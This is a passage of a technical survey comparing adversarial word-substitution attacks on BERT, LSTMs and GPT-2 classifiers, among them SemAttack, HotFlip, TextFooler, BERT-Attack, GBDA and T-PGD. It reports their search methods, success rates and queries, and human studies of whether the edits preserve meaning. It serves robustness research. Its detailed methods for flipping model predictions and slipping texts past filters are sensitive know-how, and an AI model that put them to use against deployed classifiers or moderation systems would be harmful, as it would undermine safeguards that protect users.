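Wang and colleagues compared the candidate sets with one another and with HotFlip, which also uses gradients but draws substitutes from the whole vocabulary. The table shows the results for BERT, untargeted first and targeted second. On SNLI, the attacks could edit only the hypothesis.

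| Attack | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: words changed (%) | SNLI: success (%) | SNLI: words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.5 / 24.0 | 14.9 / 44.9 | 83.3 / 44.9 | 27.0 / 30.3 |
| SemAttack, typos | 42.4 / 9.3 | 4.7 / 9.1 | 21.2 / 10.2 | 13.1 / 16.5 |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 84.6 / 69.3 | 6.7 / 13.9 | 53.8 / 23.2 | 14.8 / 22.3 |
| SemAttack, contextual | 91.3 / 79.7 | 4.7 / 11.1 | 90.2 / 69.7 | 15.3 / 26.9 |
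| SemAttack, all three | 97.6 / 93.8 | 4.3 / 10.2 | 92.6 / 72.6 | 15.6 / 20.0 |

Contextual neighbours accounted for most of the attack's success. On SNLI, adding the other two sets raised untargeted success by only 2.4 points. The combination helped more with targeted attacks on Yelp, which are harder. It raised their success rate from 79.7% to 93.8% and slightly reduced the number of words changed. In one Yelp review, a customer of the travel service AAA complains that the staff could not help with a trip to Belize. Replacing "trip" with "voyage" changed the prediction from one star to five.

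HotFlip had far more words to choose from, yet it succeeded less often and changed more of the text. Its targeted attacks on Yelp changed 45% of the words, about 61 in an average review, and still succeeded only 24% of the time. A larger candidate set evidently doesn't make up for a weaker search. However, Wang and colleagues had to adapt HotFlip for targeted attacks, which it was not designed for, so the targeted comparison is weaker evidence about the original method.

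When the attack could edit only the premise of an SNLI pair, success against BERT fell to 72.7% untargeted and 46.1% targeted. Premises are longer, at 13 words on average, so the attack had more words to change, but each word probably had less effect on the label. In one successful attack, the premise described a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis was that oxen were pulling it. Changing "pulled" to "hauled" in the premise switched BERT's label from contradiction to entailment.

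The first section left open whether the success rates count texts that the model mislabelled before the attack. The weakest results indicate that they almost certainly cover only texts that the model first labelled correctly. When the attack could use only typos and edit only the premise, its untargeted success rate was 11.6%. BERT mislabelled 17.1% of the SNLI pairs before any attack, so if those pairs counted, an attack that changed nothing would have scored 17.1%. If the rates do exclude mislabelled texts, the reported fall in BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 70.6% to 2.4% compares two different sets of reviews. Over the whole test set, accuracy under attack would be 2.4% of 70.6%, or about 1.7%.

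Wang and colleagues also attacked an LSTM with self-attention, a recurrent network that learns which words to weigh most heavily. With all three candidate sets, the attack flipped 88.1% of the LSTM's Yelp labels in untargeted attacks and 84.0% in targeted ones. It had to change many more words than it did for BERT, with untargeted attacks changing 19.2% of the words, or about 26 per review. Wang and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is more robust than BERT in most settings. Typos are an exception, since on Yelp they flipped 67.2% of the LSTM's labels and 42.4% of BERT's, although they changed about three times as many words in the LSTM's reviews.

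### When the attacker can only query the model

SemAttack needs gradients, so it can't run directly on a model that returns only probabilities. For such a model, Wang and colleagues train a second model, the student, to reproduce the target model's probabilities. They attack the student, whose gradients they can compute, and then give the resulting texts to the target.

This works much less well. On Yelp, SemAttack's untargeted success rate against BERT fell from 97.6% to 67.5%. BERT-Attack, which queries the target model itself and uses a language model to propose replacements, reached 95.4% and changed about the same share of words, 4.2% against 4.0%. The older TextFooler reached 84.7% but changed 13.5% of the words. On SNLI, SemAttack reached 63.9% and BERT-Attack 88.9%.

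Wang and colleagues attribute BERT-Attack's lead mainly to its larger candidate sets, which held up to 48 words per token, including some antonyms of the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because SemAttack's success rate was 30 points higher when it had full access to the target, with the same candidate sets. Most of its shortfall must come from attacking a student model whose decision boundary differs from the target's.

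The targeted results support this reading. On Yelp, SemAttack's targeted success rate against BERT was 72.4%, higher than its untargeted rate of 67.5% and slightly higher than BERT-Attack's 71.1%. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the targeted search was more effective even as an untargeted attack. It changed 11.7% of the words, compared with 4.0% for the untargeted search. These larger changes probably explain its higher success rate, because a text that only just crosses the student's boundary often stays on the original side of the target model's boundary, while a larger change is more likely to cross both.

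SemAttack flipped 74.1% of the LSTM's Yelp labels in untargeted attacks, compared with 65.0% for BERT-Attack. But it changed 30.6% of the words, compared with 2.2% for BERT-Attack. The higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that SemAttack is the better attack, since BERT-Attack might have matched it if it had been allowed to change as many words.

Wang and colleagues compare SemAttack's fewer than 100 queries per text with the hundreds that BERT-Attack and TextFooler need, but this comparison also needs care. With full access, each SemAttack query also requires a backward pass to get the gradient. Without full access, the attacker has to query the target to train the student before the attack can begin.

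### What the settings change

The search has two constants, c and κ, and a choice of norm for measuring the movements' length. Wang and colleagues varied the constants in targeted attacks on BERT's labels for Yelp reviews.

Wang and colleagues fixed κ at 10 and tried values of c from 1 to 10,000. Raising c makes the length of the movements count for less, and at first, as expected, it led to more flips and more changed words. Past some point, success fell while the number of changed words stayed high. They chose c = 100 for Yelp, the value with the highest success, and c = 10,000 for SNLI.

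SemAttack tested required margins (κ) from 0 to 15 with c fixed at 100. The margin had little effect on the success rate but a large effect on the number of words changed. The worked example suggests why. Candidate B, with a margin of −1.1, satisfies a required margin of 1 but not one of 5, so with the larger requirement the search would continue after the label had flipped, and in a longer text it would start to change other words. The published results use κ = 1 for Yelp and κ = 0 for SNLI. The perturbation rate therefore depends partly on how far past the boundary the attack has to go, and two studies with different required margins would report different rates for the same model.

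The choice of norm can affect how many words the attack changes, because the loss measures the length of the perturbation, not the number of words changed. The main experiments use the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. Suppose an attack can succeed either by moving one embedding 3 units or by moving two embeddings 2 units each, with every movement along a single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is 3 in the first case and √8, or about 2.83, in the second, so minimizing it favors changing two words. The ℓ1 norm, which sums absolute values, is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so minimizing it favors changing one.

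Wang and colleagues tested both norms on Chinese news headlines, with every character in the vocabulary as a candidate. With c and κ both at 10, targeted attacks succeeded 79.7% of the time under ℓ1, changing 2.0 characters on average, and 94.5% of the time under ℓ2, changing 3.0. Raising both constants to 30 increased ℓ1's success to 89.8% but also increased its changes to 3.3 characters per headline, so ℓ2 did better at a similar number of changes. In untargeted attacks the norms were almost equal, and both succeeded more than 98% of the time with fewer than two characters changed.

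Larger candidate sets also gave higher success rates in both English and Chinese. In English, once the sets were large enough, another language model, GPT-2, assigned higher probability to the resulting texts, perhaps because the search could more often find a replacement that fitted the sentence.

### Chinese headlines

Chinese is a useful comparison because Chinese BERT processes text character by character. A wrong character is therefore still a single token, unlike most English misspellings, so projection can return it directly. The typo set for Chinese consists of characters that look like the original or sound the same.

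For headlines, Wang and colleagues used THUNews, a collection from the site Sina News with 14 categories. Each character had an average of 8.53 typos, 0.27 WordNet synonyms and 17.06 contextual neighbours as possible substitutes. Untargeted attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time with typos, 15.6% with WordNet synonyms and 95.0% with contextual neighbours. With all three combined, untargeted attacks succeeded 99.0% of the time, changing about two characters per headline, and targeted attacks succeeded 92.1% of the time. Typos were far more effective than in English, while synonyms failed mainly because most characters had none. In a headline about what can attract China's overseas students, replacing one character of the word for "what" with a homophone that people often write by mistake changed the label from Education to Entertainment.

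The results were similar for a private dataset of account descriptions from the messaging service WeChat, which BERT sorted into 11 kinds of financial business. With all three sets, the attack succeeded in 98.7% of untargeted attempts, changing 4.6% of the characters, and in 98.0% of targeted attempts, changing 8.7%. HotFlip succeeded in 95.2% of untargeted attempts but failed in every targeted one. When the attacker could only query the model, SemAttack's untargeted success rate fell to 58.6% on the headlines and 54.5% on the WeChat descriptions, a steeper drop than for English reviews.

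SemAttack grew out of an earlier attack on the same two Chinese tasks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) used the same loss but no candidate sets, so projection could return any character. The attack changed the label of every headline it was tried on, replacing as few as 1.6 characters on average. In a report that youngsters had killed a shop's female owner, it replaced the character for "female" with the surname Yu, and the label changed from Society to Entertainment. Wang, Pan and colleagues found that this character appeared in the training data only in entertainment news. The label change alone would not have provided this evidence about what the model had learned.

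Wang, Pan and colleagues also ran a control that the English experiments lack. They replaced two randomly chosen characters in each headline with random characters from other parts of the embedding space, and only 4.0% of the labels flipped. For the WeChat descriptions, with three random replacements, 0.6% flipped. Most small edits, even nonsensical ones, therefore leave a text on the same side of the boundary, and the attack succeeds because it finds the few that move the text across.

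The later paper reuses some of these results in its comparison of norms. Its success rates and character counts for ℓ2 match the earlier paper's to the last digit, but the papers differ on two details. BERT's accuracy on unedited headlines is 91.8% in the earlier paper and 81.8% in the later one, so one figure is probably a misprint. The target label in the targeted attacks is Entertainment in the earlier paper and Technology in the later one.

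### Which classes flip most easily into which

Because a targeted attack's success rate depends on both the original and target labels, Wang and colleagues ran the attack for each pair of the 14 headline categories. Technology and Entertainment had the highest average success rates as targets, and Lottery had the lowest. Horoscope headlines were the easiest to move to another label, and Sports headlines were the hardest.

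The example headlines in Wang and colleagues' paper fit this pattern. The predicted label changes to Entertainment in all five typo examples and to Technology in three of the six WordNet synonym examples. In one synonym example, replacing "tips" with "reminders" changed the label of a notice about using bank cards during a holiday week from Finance to Technology. These examples are a selection, however, so they can't confirm the averages.

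The choice of target label also affects how much of a headline the attack has to change. When Wang and colleagues targeted one of the easy labels, 94.5% of attacks succeeded, with 3.0 characters changed on average. When they targeted whichever label came next in the dataset's numbering, an effectively arbitrary choice, 90.3% succeeded, with an average of 4.5 characters changed.

One possible explanation is that the boundaries of Technology and Entertainment run close to many headlines on other topics. Another is that the candidate sets happen to contain many characters that push the classifier towards these two labels, such as surnames, which are common in entertainment news and sound like many ordinary characters. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because an attack can only reach the parts of the boundary that its candidates lead to.

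## Other ways to search, and what the search itself contributes

SemAttack takes up to 100 small steps to find its replacements. HotFlip, the older attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient. If g is the gradient of the margin at a token's current embedding, the estimated change in the margin is

g · (e_new − e_old)

In the linear example, g is (3, 4) and the original token is at (2, 1). Moving to candidate A, at (1.6, 1.1), is a step of (−0.4, 0.1), so its score is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8. Moving to candidate B, at (0.5, 0.6), is a step of (−1.5, −0.4), so its score is −4.5 − 1.6 = −6.1. The margin starts at 5, so HotFlip predicts a margin of 4.2 for A and −1.1 for B, and therefore picks B. Both predictions are exact because this classifier is linear. In a real model the score is only an estimate, and it is usually less accurate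 for more distant words.

HotFlip picks the word that token projection would return after one very long step directly against the gradient, and its score does not penalise distant words. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, criticise one-off steps because they can go beyond the range where the linear approximation holds.

HotFlip's advantage is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass to score every replacement at every position. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising texts after each change and computes new gradients for each of them. Keeping 10 texts over six changes takes about 60 forward and 60 backward passes. For a 135-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000, running the model on every option in the same search would take up to 243 million forward passes.

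HotFlip made a character-level network mislabel more than 90% of AG News items, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. For whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They found just 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, or 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues let HotFlip choose from the whole vocabulary, and it flipped most of BERT's Yelp labels. The models also differ, but the restriction on replacements probably explains much of the gap between the two word-level results.

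### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker without access to gradients can measure the effect of an edit by making it and running the model. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the probability of the correct label. It then goes down the ranking and tries to replace each word.

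TextFooler starts with a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together. It drops candidates with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much according to a similarity model. If any remaining candidate flips the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the target model's confidence, if any does, and moves on to the next word. In one negative film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped an LSTM's label to positive.

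*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan with two changes. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and it gets candidates from BERT's own predictions of which words fit each position. The original word stays unmasked during these predictions, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One pass through BERT gives candidates for the whole text. In a complaint about a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*, replacing only "story" with "plot" changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

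On Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%, using 273 queries per review and changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6%, using 743 queries and changing 12.8%. Candidates that suit the sentence therefore seem to require fewer queries and edits.

### Searching over probabilities

GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack) searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give each position in the text one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary. A 135-token review needs about four million numbers with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Softmax turns the numbers at each position into probabilities. The original token's number starts at 12 or 15 and all the others start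 at zero, which gives the original token an initial probability of about 84% or 99%.

During its search, GBDA gives the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each position. It draws the weights at random from Gumbel-softmax, a version of T3's softmax mixture with random noise added, so it can compute an exact gradient for each draw and doesn't need the substitute gradient that SemAttack leaves unspecified. The gradient for the weight of a token with embedding e is g · e, so the difference between two tokens' gradients is HotFlip's score. GBDA recomputes it in each of 100 rounds.

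The loss combines a required margin, like SemAttack's κ, with penalties for unlikely wording and for lost similarity to the original. After the last round, the attack draws texts from the distribution until one flips the label. It may need several draws, because an average can be across the boundary even when some of the texts it averages are not. In the linear example, an average with 10% of the weight on the original token and 90% on B has a margin of −0.49, but one draw in ten returns the original token, which has a margin of 5.

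With full access, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.5%. Guo and colleagues also optimised distributions on GPT-2 and tested texts drawn from them on BERT, using only the labels it returned. This reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with 107 queries per item. On Yelp, the transferred texts reduced accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for the direct attack, presumably because the transfer attack could draw up to 1,000 texts and the direct attack only 100.

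### Decoding moved embeddings

T-PGD, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, is closer to SemAttack. Both add small changes to the embeddings and accumulate them over many steps, but T-PGD converts the embeddings back into words differently. It runs the changed embeddings through some of the layers of a local BERT model, then uses the output layer that BERT was pretrained with to predict a word from the vector at each position. Because BERT's layers have already mixed context into each vector, the word at one position can depend on changes at all the others.

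When the attack decodes from a later layer, its texts are closer to the original but flip the model's prediction less often. Yuan and colleagues chose layer 10 for the film-review sentences of SST-2 and layer 7 for AG News. They also penalise movements that make the original text hard to recover. Without this penalty, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

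All the gradients come from the local model, and the target model supplies only labels. The attack queries the target only when a decoded text is new and closer to the original than the texts it has already tried.

### What each attack needs and what it can reach

The table compares these attacks with SemAttack. The last three columns come from a test in which Yuan and colleagues used SST-2 sentences to attack XLNet, a pretrained model from the same period as BERT. The test did not include SemAttack or HotFlip.

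| Attack | Needs from the target | Possible replacements | Success (%) | Queries | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | gradients | a short candidate set | – | – | – |
| HotFlip | gradients | the vocabulary, unless restricted | – | – | – |
| TextFooler | probabilities | up to 50 neighbours of each word | 89.2 | 97 | 20.2 |
| BERT-Attack | scores or probabilities | 48 predictions for each position | 97.3 | 67 | 23.8 |
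| GBDA | gradients, or labels if it transfers | the vocabulary | 56.6 | 103 | 45.0 |
| T-PGD | labels | any words the local model decodes | 97.3 | 211 | 14.8 |

The sentences averaged 16.5 words, so T-PGD changed two or three words and GBDA more than seven. GBDA's loss has no term for the number of changed words, which may explain part of the difference. The query counts leave out the forward and backward passes that GBDA and T-PGD run on a local model. The methods are closer in running time than these counts suggest. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per example for GBDA, while Li and colleagues report 16 seconds per IMDB review for BERT-Attack and 42 for TextFooler.

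Different attacks also tend to find different parts of the boundary. TextFooler and BERT-Attack measure the effect of each replacement directly, so they don't miss a flip because of a misleading gradient. But they choose a replacement for one word before trying the next. If two replacements each raise the margin alone but flip the label together, TextFooler will reject the first and never test the pair. SemAttack, GBDA and T-PGD change all positions at once, so they can find such combinations, although they follow gradients computed at points between texts.

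GBDA can end at a sequence of tokens that the tokenizer would not produce from any text. In one case it chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and calculated their accuracy figures after retokenizing the texts.

### How much the search adds

New attacks usually come with new candidate sets, so a higher success rate can reflect a better search or more permitted words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues separated these effects by running several search methods on the same candidate sets in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020). The table shows the share of two-label Yelp reviews on which each method fooled BERT. HowNet is a dictionary that describes words by basic units of meaning.

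| Search method | Neighbours in word vectors (%) | WordNet (%) | HowNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 |
| Words ranked by masking | 33.2 | 55.3 | 92.3 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2 | 53.7 | 77.6 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 |

The choice of candidates affected success much more than the choice of search. The ranking by masking succeeded on 33% of reviews with one set of candidates and 92% with another, while the search methods differed by 13 to 23 points when they used the same set. Beam search performed best of the four methods but needed by far the most queries. With neighbours in word vectors, it needed 5,546 queries per successful attack, compared with 187 for the ranking by masking. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for beam search, but only in proportion to length for a ranking.

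Ranking words by the length of their gradients did no better than masking in any column. Yoo and colleagues found that masking or deleting words worked at least as well as the gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons. Measuring how fast the margin falls when a word's embedding moves slightly evidently gives little more information about the word than removing it does.

Jin and colleagues found a larger effect of random order than Yoo and colleagues did, but they held the share of changed words fixed, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack go through the whole text. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead of the top-ranked ones, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film-review sentences and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. An experiment by Li and colleagues falls between these two. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, their attack left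 BERT with 7.9% accuracy when it began with the most important words, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% when it began with the least important. The attack changed 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of the words, respectively. A good ranking therefore mainly helps the attack flip labels with fewer edits.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) extends this comparison to attacks that barely search. The simplest goes through the words in random order and tries one replacement for each, chosen at random from the word's 50 nearest neighbours. It keeps the replacement if the change moves the model towards an error. Other versions always try the closest or the farthest neighbour, and one keeps sampling after the first pass. The table shows their results against BERT on film-review sentences, with no further limits on the replacements. Greedy search tests every replacement at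 every position and makes the best one.

| Method | Success (%) | Queries | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100.0 | 1,112 | 9.2 |
| Words ranked by masking | 99.6 | 154 | 16.6 |
| Random, repeated | 98.7 | 16 | 37.5 |
| Random, one pass | 68.3 | 12 | 50.6 |
| Farthest neighbour | 78.3 | 11 | 27.1 |
| Closest neighbour | 55.5 | 13 | 30.0 |

Repeated random sampling flipped almost every label with a small fraction of the computation, but it changed about four times as many words as greedy search. Greedy search is therefore almost unnecessary for finding an error, but it matters a great deal for measuring how near the boundary is. Random sampling would suggest that a 20-word sentence is seven or eight substitutions from a flip when two are enough.

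Strict limits on the replacements left the search few options to choose from. When Berger and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words, each word had an average of 0.72 permitted replacements. Further checks on grammar and meaning removed some of those. Greedy search then succeeded on 20.6% of the sentences and repeated random sampling on 17.3%. They conclude that benchmarks with such strict limits are poor tests of a search method. The low success rates also show little about the model's robustness to other edits, since most words could not be changed at all.

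### Does the choice of token matter?

Even an attack that tries random words selects among them by keeping those that help. A stricter test compares chosen edits with unselected ones. The random control for Chinese headlines did this and flipped 4% of labels, but its positions were also random. Yuan and colleagues tested the direction of T-PGD's movements by replacing them with random noise of the same mean and variance and decoding the results as before. Success against BERT on SST-2 fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. So noise can flip many labels when the attack can try repeatedly, but using the gradient's direction roughly doubles the success rate.

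*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) also held the positions fixed. It used 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and six small models that predict the next token (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). In each passage, 5% or 30% of the positions were chosen at random. At each chosen position, a HotFlip-style attack used the first-order score to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model on all of them and kept the one that raised the loss most. If none raised it, the original token stayed. The control put a random token from the vocabulary at every position the attack had changed.

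The loss is the average of −log p over the passage's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Output divergence is the number of single edits needed to turn the text the model generates from the original passage into the text it generates from the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text. Each cell gives the HotFlip value first and the random control value second.

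| Model | Loss, 5% | Loss, 30% | Divergence, 5% | Divergence, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 / 4.81 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 / 4.54 | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 / 4.38 | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 / 4.29 | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 / 4.22 | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
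| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 / 3.92 | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

HotFlip did more damage than random substitution in every comparison, so the choice of token matters, but much of the damage comes from making any edit at all. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on the unedited passages. At a 5% edit rate, random tokens raised the loss by 0.89 and HotFlip's tokens raised it by 1.46, so random edits produced about 60% of HotFlip's increase. At 30%, they produced about 65%. Divergence followed a similar pattern, and at 30% random edits had already changed most models' outputs so much that HotFlip could add little.

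Chan and colleagues also compared the vectors in the smallest GPT-2's layers for original and edited passages, at the 30% rate only, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment. HotFlip's edits reduced this similarity more than random edits did. They also caused a larger rise in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the vectors vary in. These results are consistent with the effects on the model's outputs but don't establish a mechanism.

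The study also shows that the first-order score is only a rough guide, since the token it ranks first is often not the best replacement. On the smallest GPT-2, with 30% of positions open to change, the mean loss rose from 8.91 with one candidate to 11.65 with 100. The first four additional candidates raised it by about 0.22 each, and those beyond the fiftieth by about 0.01 each. The score's first choice did only slightly better than the random tokens in the main experiment, which gave a loss of 8.52. That comparison is loose, because an attack with one candidate may change fewer positions than the random control did. Still, much of HotFlip's advantage appears to come from running the model on the shortlist. Measuring how much the gradient adds would require another control that tests 50 random tokens at each position and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.

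These results concern prediction loss, not label flips, and the models are small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The loss appears to include the model's predictions of the inserted tokens. If so, an improbable token raises the loss directly, even if it barely affects the model's other predictions. GPT-2's loss of 11.03 is consistent with this, since guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. In a classifier, an odd token affects the result only if it changes the label scores.

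## Whether the meaning and the correct label survive the edit

Running the model shows whether an attack has changed the predicted label, but whether the correct label has stayed the same depends on how people read the text. Attacks therefore approximate human judgement with tools such as synonym lists and similarity scores. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving a text's meaning, its grammar and the category people would give it. Later studies tested such claims with human readers and often found the opposite, although they didn't all ask readers the same question.

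### Four properties of an edit

An edit can change a text's meaning, change its correct label, break its grammar or make it look suspicious, and any one of these can happen without the others. Morris and colleagues illustrate three of them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but looks suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna". None of these edits would change the correct label if the task were to tell poems from news reports.

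A model's boundary wrongly separates two texts if both have the same correct label, even if the edit changed the meaning or people notice it. In one review, SemAttack changed "We really liked the bulgogi" to "We really lied the bulgogi" and made a similar change to the review's opening word, and BERT's rating fell from four stars to one. Any reader would notice the error but still recognize the review as positive.

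Grammar matters indirectly, because a badly garbled sentence may have no clear correct label. Even if it has one, a flip in the model's prediction shows where the boundary lies among texts that people rarely write.

Whether people notice an edit matters mainly for security, for instance when a message has to get past a human moderator as well as a filter. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey in which 378 people assessed more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and identified 52.4% of the changed words. People would often notice these attacks, but that is little evidence of whether the correct label survived.

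### Tightening the limits on an attack

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that an attack's changes preserved a passage's meaning, and took 4 ("Agree") as the standard. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and texts altered by an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the older attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as a plural noun after "a", which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 altered texts.

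Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter without changing its search. The original attack required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of the old and new words. The stricter version raised that minimum to 0.9. It also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and the edited sentence had to pass the grammar checker. They chose both similarity thresholds from human ratings. The table shows the results against BERT.

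| Dataset | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, but this is not the share of flips that were invalid, because a strict filter also rejects good replacements. The same word threshold left the searches of Berger and colleagues with few options. It also accounts for most of the fall. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two limits, success rose to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check changed success by less than two points.

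Part of TextFooler's original success came from letting a text drift far from the original in small steps. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that the attack compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than with the original. When they made it compare every version with the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

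### Why the automatic checks miss so much

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 4,140 adversarial news items in which PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, had swapped 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense the sentence used, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" has the right sense, but WordNet also offers "urge", which fits only when someone recommends a course of action. An automatic tool identified each word's sense, so some mismatches may be its errors, though probably not enough to reverse the result.

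Other sources of candidates did worse. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee took 30 candidates from the word vectors that TextFooler uses. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Candidates from BERT's predictions included even fewer synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

Filters don't reliably remove these words. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, a standard sentence-similarity model scored the results almost as high as it did with synonyms. Even with up to ten random common words put into a news item, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, close to the threshold of about 0.85 that many attacks use. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues relied on also misses most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, and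 the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. The stricter TextFooler often gets past the checker by changing only a verb's ending. The checker finds no grammatical errors in its texts, but a person would find many.

A replacement with the wrong sense can still leave the correct label unchanged. In one of SemAttack's reviews, a customer complains that a courier "attempted delivery three times" after hours. The attack changed "times" to "meter", a WordNet synonym from the vocabulary of poetry and music, and BERT's predicted rating went from one star to five. The new phrase is nonsense, but it gives readers no reason to think the customer was delighted. The 20.2% therefore measures how often the attack found true synonyms, and can't be used to estimate how often it found valid adversarial examples.

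### Rating meaning one word at a time

Hauser and colleagues give the most pessimistic estimate. They collected word swaps from four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidate words from BERT. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 swaps, each shown in an 11-word window of text, on a 1 to 7 scale of agreement that the change preserved the meaning, with five workers per swap. The average rating was above 5, "Somewhat Agree", for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

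Hauser and colleagues then counted an attack as valid only if all its swaps would pass. If p is the share of swaps that pass, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ, assuming the swaps are independent. For TextFooler, that is 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid. They therefore concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

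Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps are not independent, but argue that their estimate is more likely too generous than too harsh. The bigger limitation for studying the boundary is that their standard is much stricter than requiring an unchanged label. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item. If one of the nine shifts the meaning of its phrase, the whole attack counts as invalid, even if the other 30 words make it clear that the item is about sport.

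The wording of such surveys also has a large effect. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, perhaps because both words fit the same sentences. The team had to add a note explaining the difference. Both they and Morris and colleagues warn that earlier surveys were biased because they asked whether two long texts were "similar". People tend to say yes when only a few words differ, whatever those words are.

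### Asking people for the label

The more direct test is to ask people to label the edited text. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) did this in *Elephant in the Room* for three attacks on an LSTM that labelled short Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For each attack, at a weaker and a stronger setting, they sampled 25 reviews whose LSTM label had flipped from positive to negative and 25 whose label had flipped the other way. Workers answered "Positive", "Negative" or "Cannot tell", and had to get at least 80% of the control questions right to keep working.

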